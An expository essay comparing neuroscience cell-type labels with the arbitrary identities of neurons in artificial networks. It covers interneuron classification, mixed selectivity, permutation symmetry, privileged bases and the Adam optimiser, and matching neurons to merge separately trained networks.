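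When neurons vary along a gradient, the number of types depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. Yao and colleagues got more clusters for some hindbrain neurons by relaxing their test. Biologists broadly agree on five classes of inhibitory neuron in the mouse cortex: PV, SST, VIP, and two more with the marker genes *Lamp5* and *Sncg*. They count the subtypes within those classes differently. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, start from a gene-based analysis that found 60 subtypes in visual cortex. The review *microRNA-dependent regulation of gene expression in GABAergic interneurons* cites a scheme with 28, which requires shape and electrical behaviour to agree with the genes. *Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter the identity and survival of specific cortical interneuron subtypes* counts 34 and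 notes that the field has reached no consensus. The counts differ partly because the data differ, but the criteria also vary.

### What gene activity predicts in a living mouse

Patch-seq shows how a neuron in a slice reacts to injected current, but not what it does while an animal is looking at something. Bugeon and colleagues wanted to know both the activity and the fine type of the same cells. An ordinary Cre line can't provide this because it labels only one broad group at a time.

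The team used a microscope and a glowing activity sensor to record neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex of four mice. The mice ran or rested on a floating ball in front of screens showing drifting stripes, natural images or plain grey. The team then froze each brain, cut the recorded region into sections 15 micrometres thick and located the RNA of 72 genes in every section. They aligned the sections with the microscope images to match the recorded cells to their gene activity. In 17 sessions they identified 1,090 inhibitory neurons, which they sorted into 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes.

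At each level, a statistical test compared cells that shared a label with cells that did not. The table gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the labels did not matter.

| Level of label | Response to drifting stripes | Change in activity with brain state |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | P < 0.0001 | P < 0.0001 |
| Type within a subclass | P = 0.99 | P = 0.022 |
| Subtype within a type | P = 0.49 | P = 0.014 |

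"Brain state" here means whether the animal was running or in a resting state in which the activity of excitatory neurons rises and falls together in slow waves. Subclass helped predict how cells responded to the stripes, which almost always suppressed *Sncg* cells and mostly excited PV and SST cells. Knowing the type or subtype as well did not detectably improve that prediction, but it did help predict when a cell would be active. One PV type, probably basket cells, fired most in the resting state, while another, probably chandelier cells, fired more during running. Averaging over all PV cells can therefore cancel out these opposite effects.

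Much of this variation followed a single gradient. Bugeon and colleagues computed the first principal component of the gene counts, the combined score that captures the most variation between cells, without using the neural activity data. This score accounted for 70 per cent of the differences in state modulation that gene activity could explain, not 70 per cent of all the differences. For individual cells the link can be loose. Across two neighbouring *Lamp5* subtypes, a cell's position on the gradient correlated with its state modulation at r = −0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation from cell to cell. Position on the gradient still predicted state modulation better than the subtype label did, in line with the blurred borders that Scala and colleagues found.

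Subtypes may differ in their visual responses by too little to detect with this many cells. However, the same kind of test on the same cells detected subtype differences in state modulation, so any visual differences are probably subtle. A bigger limitation is that the study classified only inhibitory neurons, and a typical session included 393 pyramidal neurons but only 89 identified inhibitory ones.

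Broad classes seem to behave consistently across regions. *Integrating endocannabinoid signaling, CCK interneurons, and hippocampal circuit dynamics in behaving animals* reports that PV basket cells and a second kind of basket cell have opposite activity patterns in the hippocampus. It reports the same opposition in the visual cortex between PV cells and *Sncg* cells, the counterparts of that second kind. It is harder to predict from a cell's class what its activity encodes. *Behavioral decomposition reveals rich encoding structure employed across neocortex in rats* compared fast-spiking neurons, which are mostly inhibitory, with regular-spiking ones, which are mostly excitatory, and found that both encoded similar ranges of the animal's actions. The brain area was not much more informative. In each of the visual, auditory, motor and somatosensory (touch) regions, between 51 and 58 per cent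 of neurons encoded at least one action, and the distribution of actions was similar in all four.

### Why a neuron might respond to a mixture

Most of the action-encoding neurons in those rats responded to several actions. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, meaning that a neuron's response depends on a combination of variables, such as what the animal sees and what it is about to do. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixing is useful because it lets a very simple downstream neuron produce many different responses.

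A small example shows why. Suppose one specialised neuron encodes colour (c = 1 for red, 0 for black) and another encodes shape (s = 1 for a circle, 0 for a square). A downstream neuron multiplies the two signals by weights a and b and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. It can fire only for red objects, or only for circles. But no choice of weights or threshold makes it fire only for red circles and black squares. Firing for black squares requires θ < 0, and not firing for red squares or black circles requires a ≤ θ and b ≤ θ. Then a + b ≤ 2θ, which is less than θ because θ is negative, so the neuron doesn't fire for red circles.

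If we add a mixed neuron m that fires only for red circles, the sum 2m − c − s is 0 for both wanted combinations and −1 for the other two, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. With enough different mixtures, a downstream neuron can learn a new rule by changing its weights, without any change to the population feeding it. But no single neuron in such a population has a role that is simple to describe.

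Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested whether neurons in the rat's posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in many kinds of behaviour, fall into groups that each represent particular variables. Recordings from rats making decisions that drew on more than one sense pointed to a single population without such groups. The population's activity varied along different dimensions when the rat was deciding than when it was moving. Raposo and colleagues suggest that the rest of the brain reads this activity in whatever way the animal currently needs.

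### Where in the cortex categories hold

Results from one region may not hold for the whole cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical areas in mice that were all performing the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials, 80 per cent of the images appeared on the left; in others, 80 per cent appeared on the right.

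For every neuron, the team estimated how strongly its firing depended on each of eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Each neuron became a point in an eight-dimensional space. An algorithm divided the points from one area into clusters and computed a silhouette score, which is high if neurons lie close to others in their own cluster and far from neurons in other clusters.

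A high score is not enough, because an algorithm of this kind will cut any cloud of points into pieces, and a stretched cloud can score well without containing real groups. So Posani and colleagues generated artificial data from a single smooth cloud with the same mean, the same covariances and the same number of neurons, and repeated the clustering many times. Their measure was

z = (S − μ) / σ

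where S is the score of the real neurons, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the artificial scores. The control made a difference. In one prefrontal area the sorted data seemed to show groups, including one driven by whisker movement, but its score was no higher than those of the artificial clouds.

Only three of the areas with at least 50 usable neurons had significant clusters: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that serves the forelimb. Clustering weakened along the route from sensory to cognitive areas, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between an area's position on that route and its z. When the team pooled neurons from areas without significant clusters, clusters appeared in the combined touch and movement areas (z of about 7) and in the cortex as a whole, but not in the combined prefrontal areas.

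Area labels thus predict fairly well what neurons do on average, but poorly what any one neuron does. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026 with the same overall conclusion. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that a neuron's responses revealed the larger cortical module it belonged to with surprising accuracy. Posani compares this to a map of voters, which has clear regional blocs but mixed opinions in every neighbourhood.

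Neurons in sensory areas can fall into categories and still respond to several variables, including non-sensory ones. The clusters in the mouse's primary visual area depended on the block, whisker movement and the animal's choice as well as on contrast. Zhang and Zador (2023), in *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats*, found that single neurons in this area carried diverse combinations of task features. In a brain-scanning study, *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, areas that prefer one category of object responded to features of that category and to more varied ones, arranged in distinct clusters.

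The frontal cortex is more contested. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* cites a 2019 paper and a 2021 follow-up that found specialised neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex, tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, replies that single-electrode recordings can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli. That could explain why older studies found so many specialised neurons, but not why researchers find clusters when they test a whole population for them. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes newer evidence for clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks. Posani and colleagues used only one task and eight variables, so they could easily have missed such clusters. Stefano Fusi, another co-author, acknowledges that neurons may respond differently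 in emotional, real-world situations.

Functional groups in the prefrontal cortex, if they exist, may not follow anatomical borders. Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did* reports a mouse study from the Karolinska Institute in which prefrontal function followed firing patterns in networks that spread across several areas. Area labels seem least informative in the prefrontal cortex, where researchers most need help.

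### A chip with perfect landmarks

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a system with close to perfect labels, including sharp borders and a complete wiring diagram. A transistor in a microprocessor passes all three tests for a landmark. Its position identifies it without any theory of its function, every copy of the chip has the same transistor, and a researcher can switch it off in a simulation.

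*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, describes a study in which researchers simulated a simple chip in full and examined it with the standard methods of brain research. They worked out what individual transistors responded to and removed transistors to see what failed. They also computed signals like those an electrode picks up from a patch of tissue, reduced the activity of many transistors to a few dimensions, and looked for correlations between transistors and the chip's behaviour. Because engineers designed the chip, there was a correct answer to compare with, and the analyses did not recover it. For instance, removing a transistor may stop a program from running, but that doesn't make the transistor responsible for the program.

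The essay replies that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers build computers in layers and keep each layer independent of the others, so that the same program can run on different hardware. There is little reason for a single transistor to track anything in the outside world. Development and learning, by contrast, adjust a nervous system gradually and as a whole, which may tie its parts more closely to the environment and to behaviour. The same methods have produced more results in brains than in the chip. Researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, erased specific memories in animals, and predicted from neural activity where an animal will go next.

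This is a good answer to the charge that the methods of neuroscience are useless, but a weaker defence of the explanations they lead to. The essay concedes that nobody can yet explain how a brain turns a given input into a given action as fully as an engineer can explain a chip. It also acknowledges that gradual learning is a guess at what makes the difference.

### What the labels are good for

The worm *C. elegans* is a fairer test than a chip because its nervous system evolved. Biologists have had its wiring diagram and a name for every neuron since 1986, yet they could not calculate from these how activity would flow through the network. The diagram left out the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits, and the chemical signals that travel between neurons without a synapse. Researchers did not record from most of the neurons in the worm's head at once until the 2010s,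 and they are still working out how this activity produces behaviour.

The names were useful long before that. Different laboratories could destroy or record from the same pair of cells, AVAL and AVAR, and agree that they help the animal crawl backwards. In mammals, studying cell types has sometimes led to insights about the computation itself. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give the example of dopamine neurons, whose activity helped researchers realise that the brain learns from errors in its predictions of reward. Another example is a pair of cell types in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in choosing actions. They carry different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2, and belong to separate "go" and "no-go" pathways.

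In those cases the label separated cells with different roles in the computation. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that many biological details do not work that way. They distinguish details that constrain which algorithm a brain can use, such as the energy cost of firing, from those that only support whatever algorithm it uses. One of their examples of the second kind is the variety of interneuron types, which helps to keep activity stable. They admit that the thesis is "a long way from substantiated" and still advise theorists to learn the details, because experiments depend on them. Without a marker gene, nobody could silence the PV cells of one area in ten mice and have another laboratory repeat the result. But if the neurons in that area mix several variables, the experiment may show only that the mice choose badly when those cells are silenced, not how the area combines what the mice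 see with what they expect.

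## Why artificial neurons can be swapped without changing the network

An artificial neuron has no marker gene and is identified only by its position in a list, such as number 2760 in layer 28. That position is arbitrary, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output for any input.

### Reordering a layer

In a plain network without a residual stream, layer i computes its activations from those of the layer before:

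xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Each row of the matrix Wᵢ holds the input weights of one neuron, bᵢ holds one constant per neuron, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The next layer multiplies xᵢ by Wᵢ₊₁, which has one column for each neuron in layer i.

A permutation matrix P contains only zeros and ones and reorders any list it multiplies. To reorder the neurons of layer i, replace Wᵢ with PWᵢ and bᵢ with Pbᵢ, which reorders the rows. Then replace Wᵢ₊₁ with Wᵢ₊₁Pᵀ, which reorders the columns to match. The activations become

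σ(PWᵢxᵢ₋₁ + Pbᵢ) = Pσ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) = Pxᵢ

The first equality is the key step, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out. It holds because σ does the same thing to every entry, so reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering afterwards. The next layer then computes

(Wᵢ₊₁Pᵀ)(Pxᵢ) = Wᵢ₊₁xᵢ

because Pᵀ undoes P. The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. This is permutation symmetry.

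A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂)

For the input x = (3, 1), the neurons have activations 2 and 1, and y = 4 + 3 = 7. If we list the second neuron first, the activations become (1, 2), the output weights become (3, 2), and y = 3 + 4 = 7 again. The output weights have to move with the neurons. If they stayed at (2, 3), y would be 8.

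A layer of 256 neurons has 256! equivalent orderings, about 10⁵⁰⁷. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of orderings has more than 53,000 digits, and each layer can be reordered independently. In networks for images, the interchangeable units are often filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies across the image. The units in the last layer are not interchangeable, because each stands for a particular answer.

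Training doesn't favour any of these orderings. The starting weights of all neurons in a layer normally come from the same random distribution, and the update rule is the same for each neuron, so a trained network and a shuffled copy of it are equally likely. The neurons become different from one another only because their starting weights are random. Two neurons with the same input and output weights receive the same updates and stay identical. This is one case of a general result about reflection symmetries in Ziyin (2024), *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*.

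Signals such as Sonic hedgehog make the cells of an embryo differ in the same way in every animal, whereas the differences between artificial neurons start from random initial weights, which change with every seed.

### Rescaled neurons and reordered heads

Besides reordering neurons, we can also rescale them without changing the output. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights by a and divide its output weights by a. In the example, 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 0.2·ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂). The neuron's activation at (3, 1) rises from 2 to 20, but y is still 7. The size of an activation therefore means little without the output weights.

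Llama's neurons, which add SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × w to the residual stream, allow a similar change. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that one can multiply u by any nonzero number and divide w by the same number without changing the model's behaviour. If that number is −1, both vectors change sign. Neuron 2760 favours "John" when its activation is negative, because it then adds a multiple of −w. After the change, its activation would be positive and its new output vector would favour "John" directly. The sign of a neuron's activation is therefore a convention, although its positive and negative activations can still serve different functions.

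*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general rule. If a quantity changes when the weights are rewritten in a way that leaves the function unchanged, it is a property of how the weights are written, not of the model. A neuron's number and the sign and size of its activation can all change in this way, but the set of inputs that open its gate stays the same.

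Attention heads allow more freedom than neurons. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information moves. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is as arbitrary as that of neurons. Inside a head, we can also multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M if we multiply W_K by the transpose of M⁻¹. With the tokens as the rows of X, the attention scores are then

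(XW_QM)(XW_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_QMM⁻¹W_KᵀXᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

which are the original scores. W_V and W_O allow the same trick. A single coordinate inside a head is therefore not a fixed part of the network in the way that a neuron is, because M can blend it with all the others.

The boundaries between heads, however, limit which coordinates can be swapped. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives a small example with two heads of four coordinates each. The eight coordinates can be ordered in 40,320 ways, of which only 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together. The other 39,168 mix coordinates between heads and generally change what the block computes.

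Many current models also limit M because they mark word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each pair in a head rotates at its own speed. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that M can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128. A researcher can also identify a pair by its rotation speed in any network of the same design, though this helps little in finding out what the head does.

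### Why neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not

The nonlinear function prevents a neuron from being blended with its neighbours. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace P. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), so their activations are (1, 0). A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Turning the activations gives (0, 1), but turning the inputs and then applying ReLU gives (1, 1). Because the results differ, the next layer cannot undo the turn as it undoes a permutation.

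The nonlinear function thus picks out one set of axes, one for each neuron, which researchers call a privileged basis. The term means only that the neurons are definite parts of the network, even though their order is arbitrary. It does not imply that each neuron has one describable job.

The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. Every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so a rotation in one matrix can cancel a rotation in another. The normalisation step in between divides the vector by its root mean square, which does not change when the vector rotates. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that the model's output stays the same if we apply a rotation Q to everything that components write to the stream and Qᵀ to everything they read. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction,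 but researchers can rewrite models that use it so that the theorem applies.

Coordinate 357 of the stream is therefore more arbitrary than neuron 357. Another network that computes the same function might have no matching coordinate, because the same content could be spread over all of that network's coordinates.

### How Adam makes some coordinates stand out

Some coordinates of the stream look special in trained models, although this theory predicts that none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values.

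To measure this without choosing a cut-off for "extreme", they used kurtosis, which is high if a few values are much larger than the rest:

K = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x − μ)²]²

where x runs over the coordinates of the stream for one token, and μ is their average. If the stream's contents pointed in random directions, the coordinates would look like draws from a bell curve, and K would be about 3. It was far higher. After a random rotation of the same vectors it fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values were lined up with individual coordinates.

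To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, but the effect remained. Rotating the stream of the finished model barely changed its performance, so the model did not depend on those axes. They also trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. If the rotation was the same everywhere, the large values reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations.

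That left the training method as the most likely cause. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which indicates how to reduce the error, and it works the same way in any rotated coordinate system. Adam, the usual method for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so it does not treat the axes on which the weights are stored the same as other directions.

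Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same small model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar contrast in GPT-2 models, where kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent.

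Adam is probably not the only cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens and got an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. A version trained entirely with another optimiser, Muon, still had an excess kurtosis of 361. Besides changing the optimiser, the full recipe gave all coordinates a common scale in the normalisation step and added a matrix that spreads large values from the word embeddings over many coordinates.

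The most extreme values may have a use. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that large values on the first token formed again in models with a separate, protected part of the stream for their answers. This is compatible with the evidence on Adam if ordinary training rewards a very large component and Adam tends to align it with a single coordinate.

These coordinates are a good place to look for an accidental landmark because their size makes them easy to spot without a theory of what they do. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three seeds of the language model Pythia-410m. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the run they followed closely, the largest coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000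 and were the same for ten unrelated texts. Coordinate numbers therefore fail the recurrence test, as neuron numbers do.

"The largest coordinate at the first token" is a better label. It is readable, an experimenter can set that coordinate to zero, and most standard models have one. But Park and colleagues' recipe removes it, it can shift to another token, and it covers only one to three coordinates per model.

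### What a neuron's number can and cannot tell a researcher

Within one trained network, a neuron's number reliably identifies it. Even if someone shuffled the neurons in a copy, they could still be identified by their weights. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) rescale every ReLU neuron's input weights to length 1, then pair the most similar neurons in two networks. If one network is a shuffled copy of the other, this procedure matches every neuron correctly, barring coincidences.

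For some designs, a network's function determines its neurons, apart from their order and sign. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews proofs that this is true, under certain conditions, of networks using the nonlinear function tanh. ReLU networks have more exceptions. For example, the input weights of a ReLU neuron that never fires can take many different values without affecting the output.

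When two networks are trained from different random seeds, neuron 2760 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 2760 in the other than to resemble any other neuron in that layer. The proofs about identical functions don't apply to these networks, because they behave similarly but not identically. Their neurons may differ in more than order, so researchers have to use matching algorithms to search for any counterparts.

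A brain's wiring diagram has the same permutation symmetry as an artificial network. If someone renumbered the neurons in FlyWire, a map of the fruit fly brain, and updated the table of connections to match, the wiring diagram would be the same. But a fly's neurons also have positions, developmental lineages and active genes, which biologists can identify without consulting the wiring, while an artificial neuron has only its weights.

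In transformers, even the weights are hard to compare directly between networks. A neuron's input weights determine how much it responds to each coordinate of the residual stream, but the same coordinate can hold unrelated information in two networks. Two neurons could therefore play the same role and have completely different weights.

### Landmarks that come with the design

A network's designers fix some things before training begins, and these are the same for every random seed. The table shows how the three tests apply to them and, for comparison, to a neuron's index number.

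| Label | Readability | Recurrence | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Yes | Exact within a design, approximate across designs | Easy, but affects thousands of neurons |
| Component type | Yes | In all networks with that component | Easy, but just as coarse |
| Position in a convolutional network | Yes | In all networks of that design | Easy, but affects every filter at that position |
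| Entry in the input or output vocabulary | Yes | In all models with the same vocabulary | Easy and specific |
| Number of a neuron | Yes | No | Easy and specific |

Layer depth is a real property of a network, because layers act one after another and swapping two of them generally changes the output. Depth is harder to use for comparing networks with different designs. Layer 6 is halfway through GPT-2 small but near the start of Llama-3.1-8B, and layers with the same number or the same relative depth may not have similar roles.

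Component type distinguishes attention heads, which can move information between tokens, from MLP neurons, which can't. This distinction is useful, much like knowing whether a brain cell is excitatory or inhibitory, but it doesn't distinguish between neurons in the same layer.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, come closest to having anatomy. Each unit receives input from a small patch, and units in neighbouring positions receive input from neighbouring patches. A unit near the top left responds to the top left of the image in every network of that design, much as a place in visual cortex corresponds to a place in the visual field. But the same filters operate at every position, so the position shows where a unit gets its input and not which pattern it detects. The filters themselves can be reordered. In the name of Olah's car detector, 4c:447, the first part refers to a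 definite block of InceptionV1, and the second is an arbitrary number. (Designers can also build in separate branches or give neurons places on a sheet.)

The vocabulary is the most informative of these landmarks. Each token has its own entry at the input and at the output, and the entry for "John" means the same thing in every model that uses the same list of tokens. Image classifiers also have one output unit for each category. These labels directly identify a part's role because the designers assigned it, but they apply only at the network's input and output.

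The output vocabulary also gives researchers a way to describe neurons further inside. Let U be the matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for each token, and w a neuron's output vector. Then Uw lists how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score. If Q rotates the stream, w becomes Qw and U becomes UQᵀ, and

(UQᵀ)(Qw) = Uw

so the list does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates. It can therefore show that two neurons in separately trained networks both favour "John", even if their weights look nothing alike. The comparison leaves out any effect that works through later layers, which may be most of what an early neuron does. As a label, the list also fails the readability test, because it is already a partial account of what the neuron does.

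## Finding the same neuron in separately trained networks

To find a neuron's counterpart in another network, researchers have to compare the two networks neuron by neuron. They score how similar each neuron in a layer of one network is to each neuron in the same layer of the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem.

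### Pairing three neurons with three

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three neurons. We run both networks on the same inputs and compute the correlation between the activations of each neuron in A and each neuron in B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.25. Taking the highest number first misses this pairing because B2 is only A1's second-highest match. That method pairs A1 with B1, then A3 with B3, and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.80.

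There are too many ways to pair 14,336 neurons to check them all, so researchers use methods such as the Hungarian algorithm. It turns each similarity into a distance, here 1 minus the correlation, and subtracts the smallest distance in each row from the whole row. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row, so the subtraction lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which is best. The algorithm then does the same with the columns.

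| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| A3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

A2's only zero is under B1, so A2 is matched with B1, which leaves B2 for A1 and B3 for A3. No entry is negative, so no pairing can have a lower total than one made entirely of zeros. When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do. The running time for n neurons grows roughly as n³, which is manageable.

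The algorithm always returns a full set of pairs, whether or not real counterparts exist. It would still pair A3 with B3 if their correlation were 0.10 instead of 0.60. Researchers therefore also have to check how similar the paired neurons are.

### Counterparts in image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks from different seeds to classify photographs. The networks were based on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and each correctly classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of test images. The team correlated the units of two networks over those images, then paired the units one to one with a different algorithm for the same assignment problem.

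In the first layer, 17 per cent of the units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, rising to 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third and 92 in the fourth, then falling to 75 in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.5 means one unit's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's.

The one-to-one rule explains some of the failures. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, the sixth has to be matched with an almost unrelated unit. So Li and colleagues also let several units share the same best match. Correlations in the first layer still ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, which suggests that some units occur in only one of the networks. When they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

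A unit without a counterpart may carry information that the other network spreads over several units. To test this, the team predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not explain why.

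### Matching neurons to merge networks

Other researchers judged a pairing by whether it let them merge two networks by averaging their weights. Without a pairing, averaging usually fails. Take the two-neuron network

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂)

and a copy that lists its neurons in the opposite order. Both return 9 for the input (1, 3). If we average their weights position by position, both neurons become ReLU(0.5x₁) with an output weight of 2.5, and the merged network returns 2.5. It ignores x₂ altogether. If we first put the copy's neurons back in the original order, the average is the original network.

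The usual measure of how badly averaging fails is the loss barrier:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

Here A and B are the two sets of weights, λ runs from 0 to 1, and L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A barrier of zero means that no mixture of A and B has a higher loss than the average of their two losses.

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested this with three methods for finding the order. One matches activations, as in the example above, and handles each layer separately. Another, which trains the ordering itself to reduce the merged network's loss, gave the best results but needed far more computation.

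The remaining method uses only weights and needs no data. In the first layer, neurons with similar input weights compute similar things, so we can compare those weights directly. In later layers, a neuron's input weights refer to neurons in the layer before, so the comparison makes sense only after somebody has paired those neurons. For layer i, the table of similarities is

S = AᵢPᵢ₋₁Bᵢᵀ + Aᵢ₊₁ᵀPᵢ₊₁Bᵢ₊₁

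where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the weight matrices of the two networks, and Pᵢ₋₁ and Pᵢ₊₁ reorder the neighbouring layers of B. The first term compares input weights and the second compares output weights.

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their algorithm fixes the order of every layer but one, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this with other layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes, but the result may not be the best possible pairing.

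They used these methods to merge two separately trained ResNets, a common design for image recognition. There was no barrier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, which is larger and more varied, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They suspect that wider layers would help. They also constructed networks that perform the task but that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training seems to avoid such solutions, but they could not explain exactly how.

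*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers the simpler case of linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. It proves that reordering neurons can connect perfect solutions that are otherwise in separate regions. The sign of a determinant distinguishes the regions, and swapping two neurons reverses the sign. The connecting path may be curved, however, so the proof doesn't show that averaging works.

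A successful merger is also weak evidence that any particular neuron was matched well. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that weight matching relies on the larger weights. Two networks might therefore merge well even if many neurons with small weights are poorly matched.

### One numbering for many networks

A cell atlas gives a cell type the same name in every mouse, but matching networks two at a time may not produce consistent names. Suppose neuron 5 in network A matches neuron 9 in B, and neuron 9 in B matches neuron 2 in C. Matching A with C directly may pair neuron 5 with neuron 7 in C instead of neuron 2.

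Sharma and colleagues distinguish two claims that earlier papers had conflated. "Weak" connectivity means that any two networks have some reordering that removes the barrier between them, though it may differ for each pair. "Strong" connectivity means that each network has a single reordering that works with all the others, which would give them a common numbering. They argue that the published evidence supports only the weak claim, although Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture, with one more assumption, implies the strong one.

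Their own experiments offer some support for strong connectivity. Aligning two networks with a third, unrelated one lowered the barrier between the first two, and the drop was larger in wider networks. They conjecture that a common numbering is possible if the networks are wide enough.

Merging many networks in practice also requires a reference. The procedure from Ainsworth and colleagues reorders each network's neurons to fit the average of the other networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network if the others are not yet aligned. The paper's alternative is to merge networks in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. The first network in each pair sets the order for the second, so a single arbitrary network becomes the reference for all of them.

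Sharma and colleagues also followed pairs of networks through training. The reordering that aligned the two finished networks also aligned them at each earlier step, but a reordering computed before training did not reduce the barrier afterwards. Neurons thus seem to keep the same counterparts during training, although researchers can't identify those counterparts at the start.

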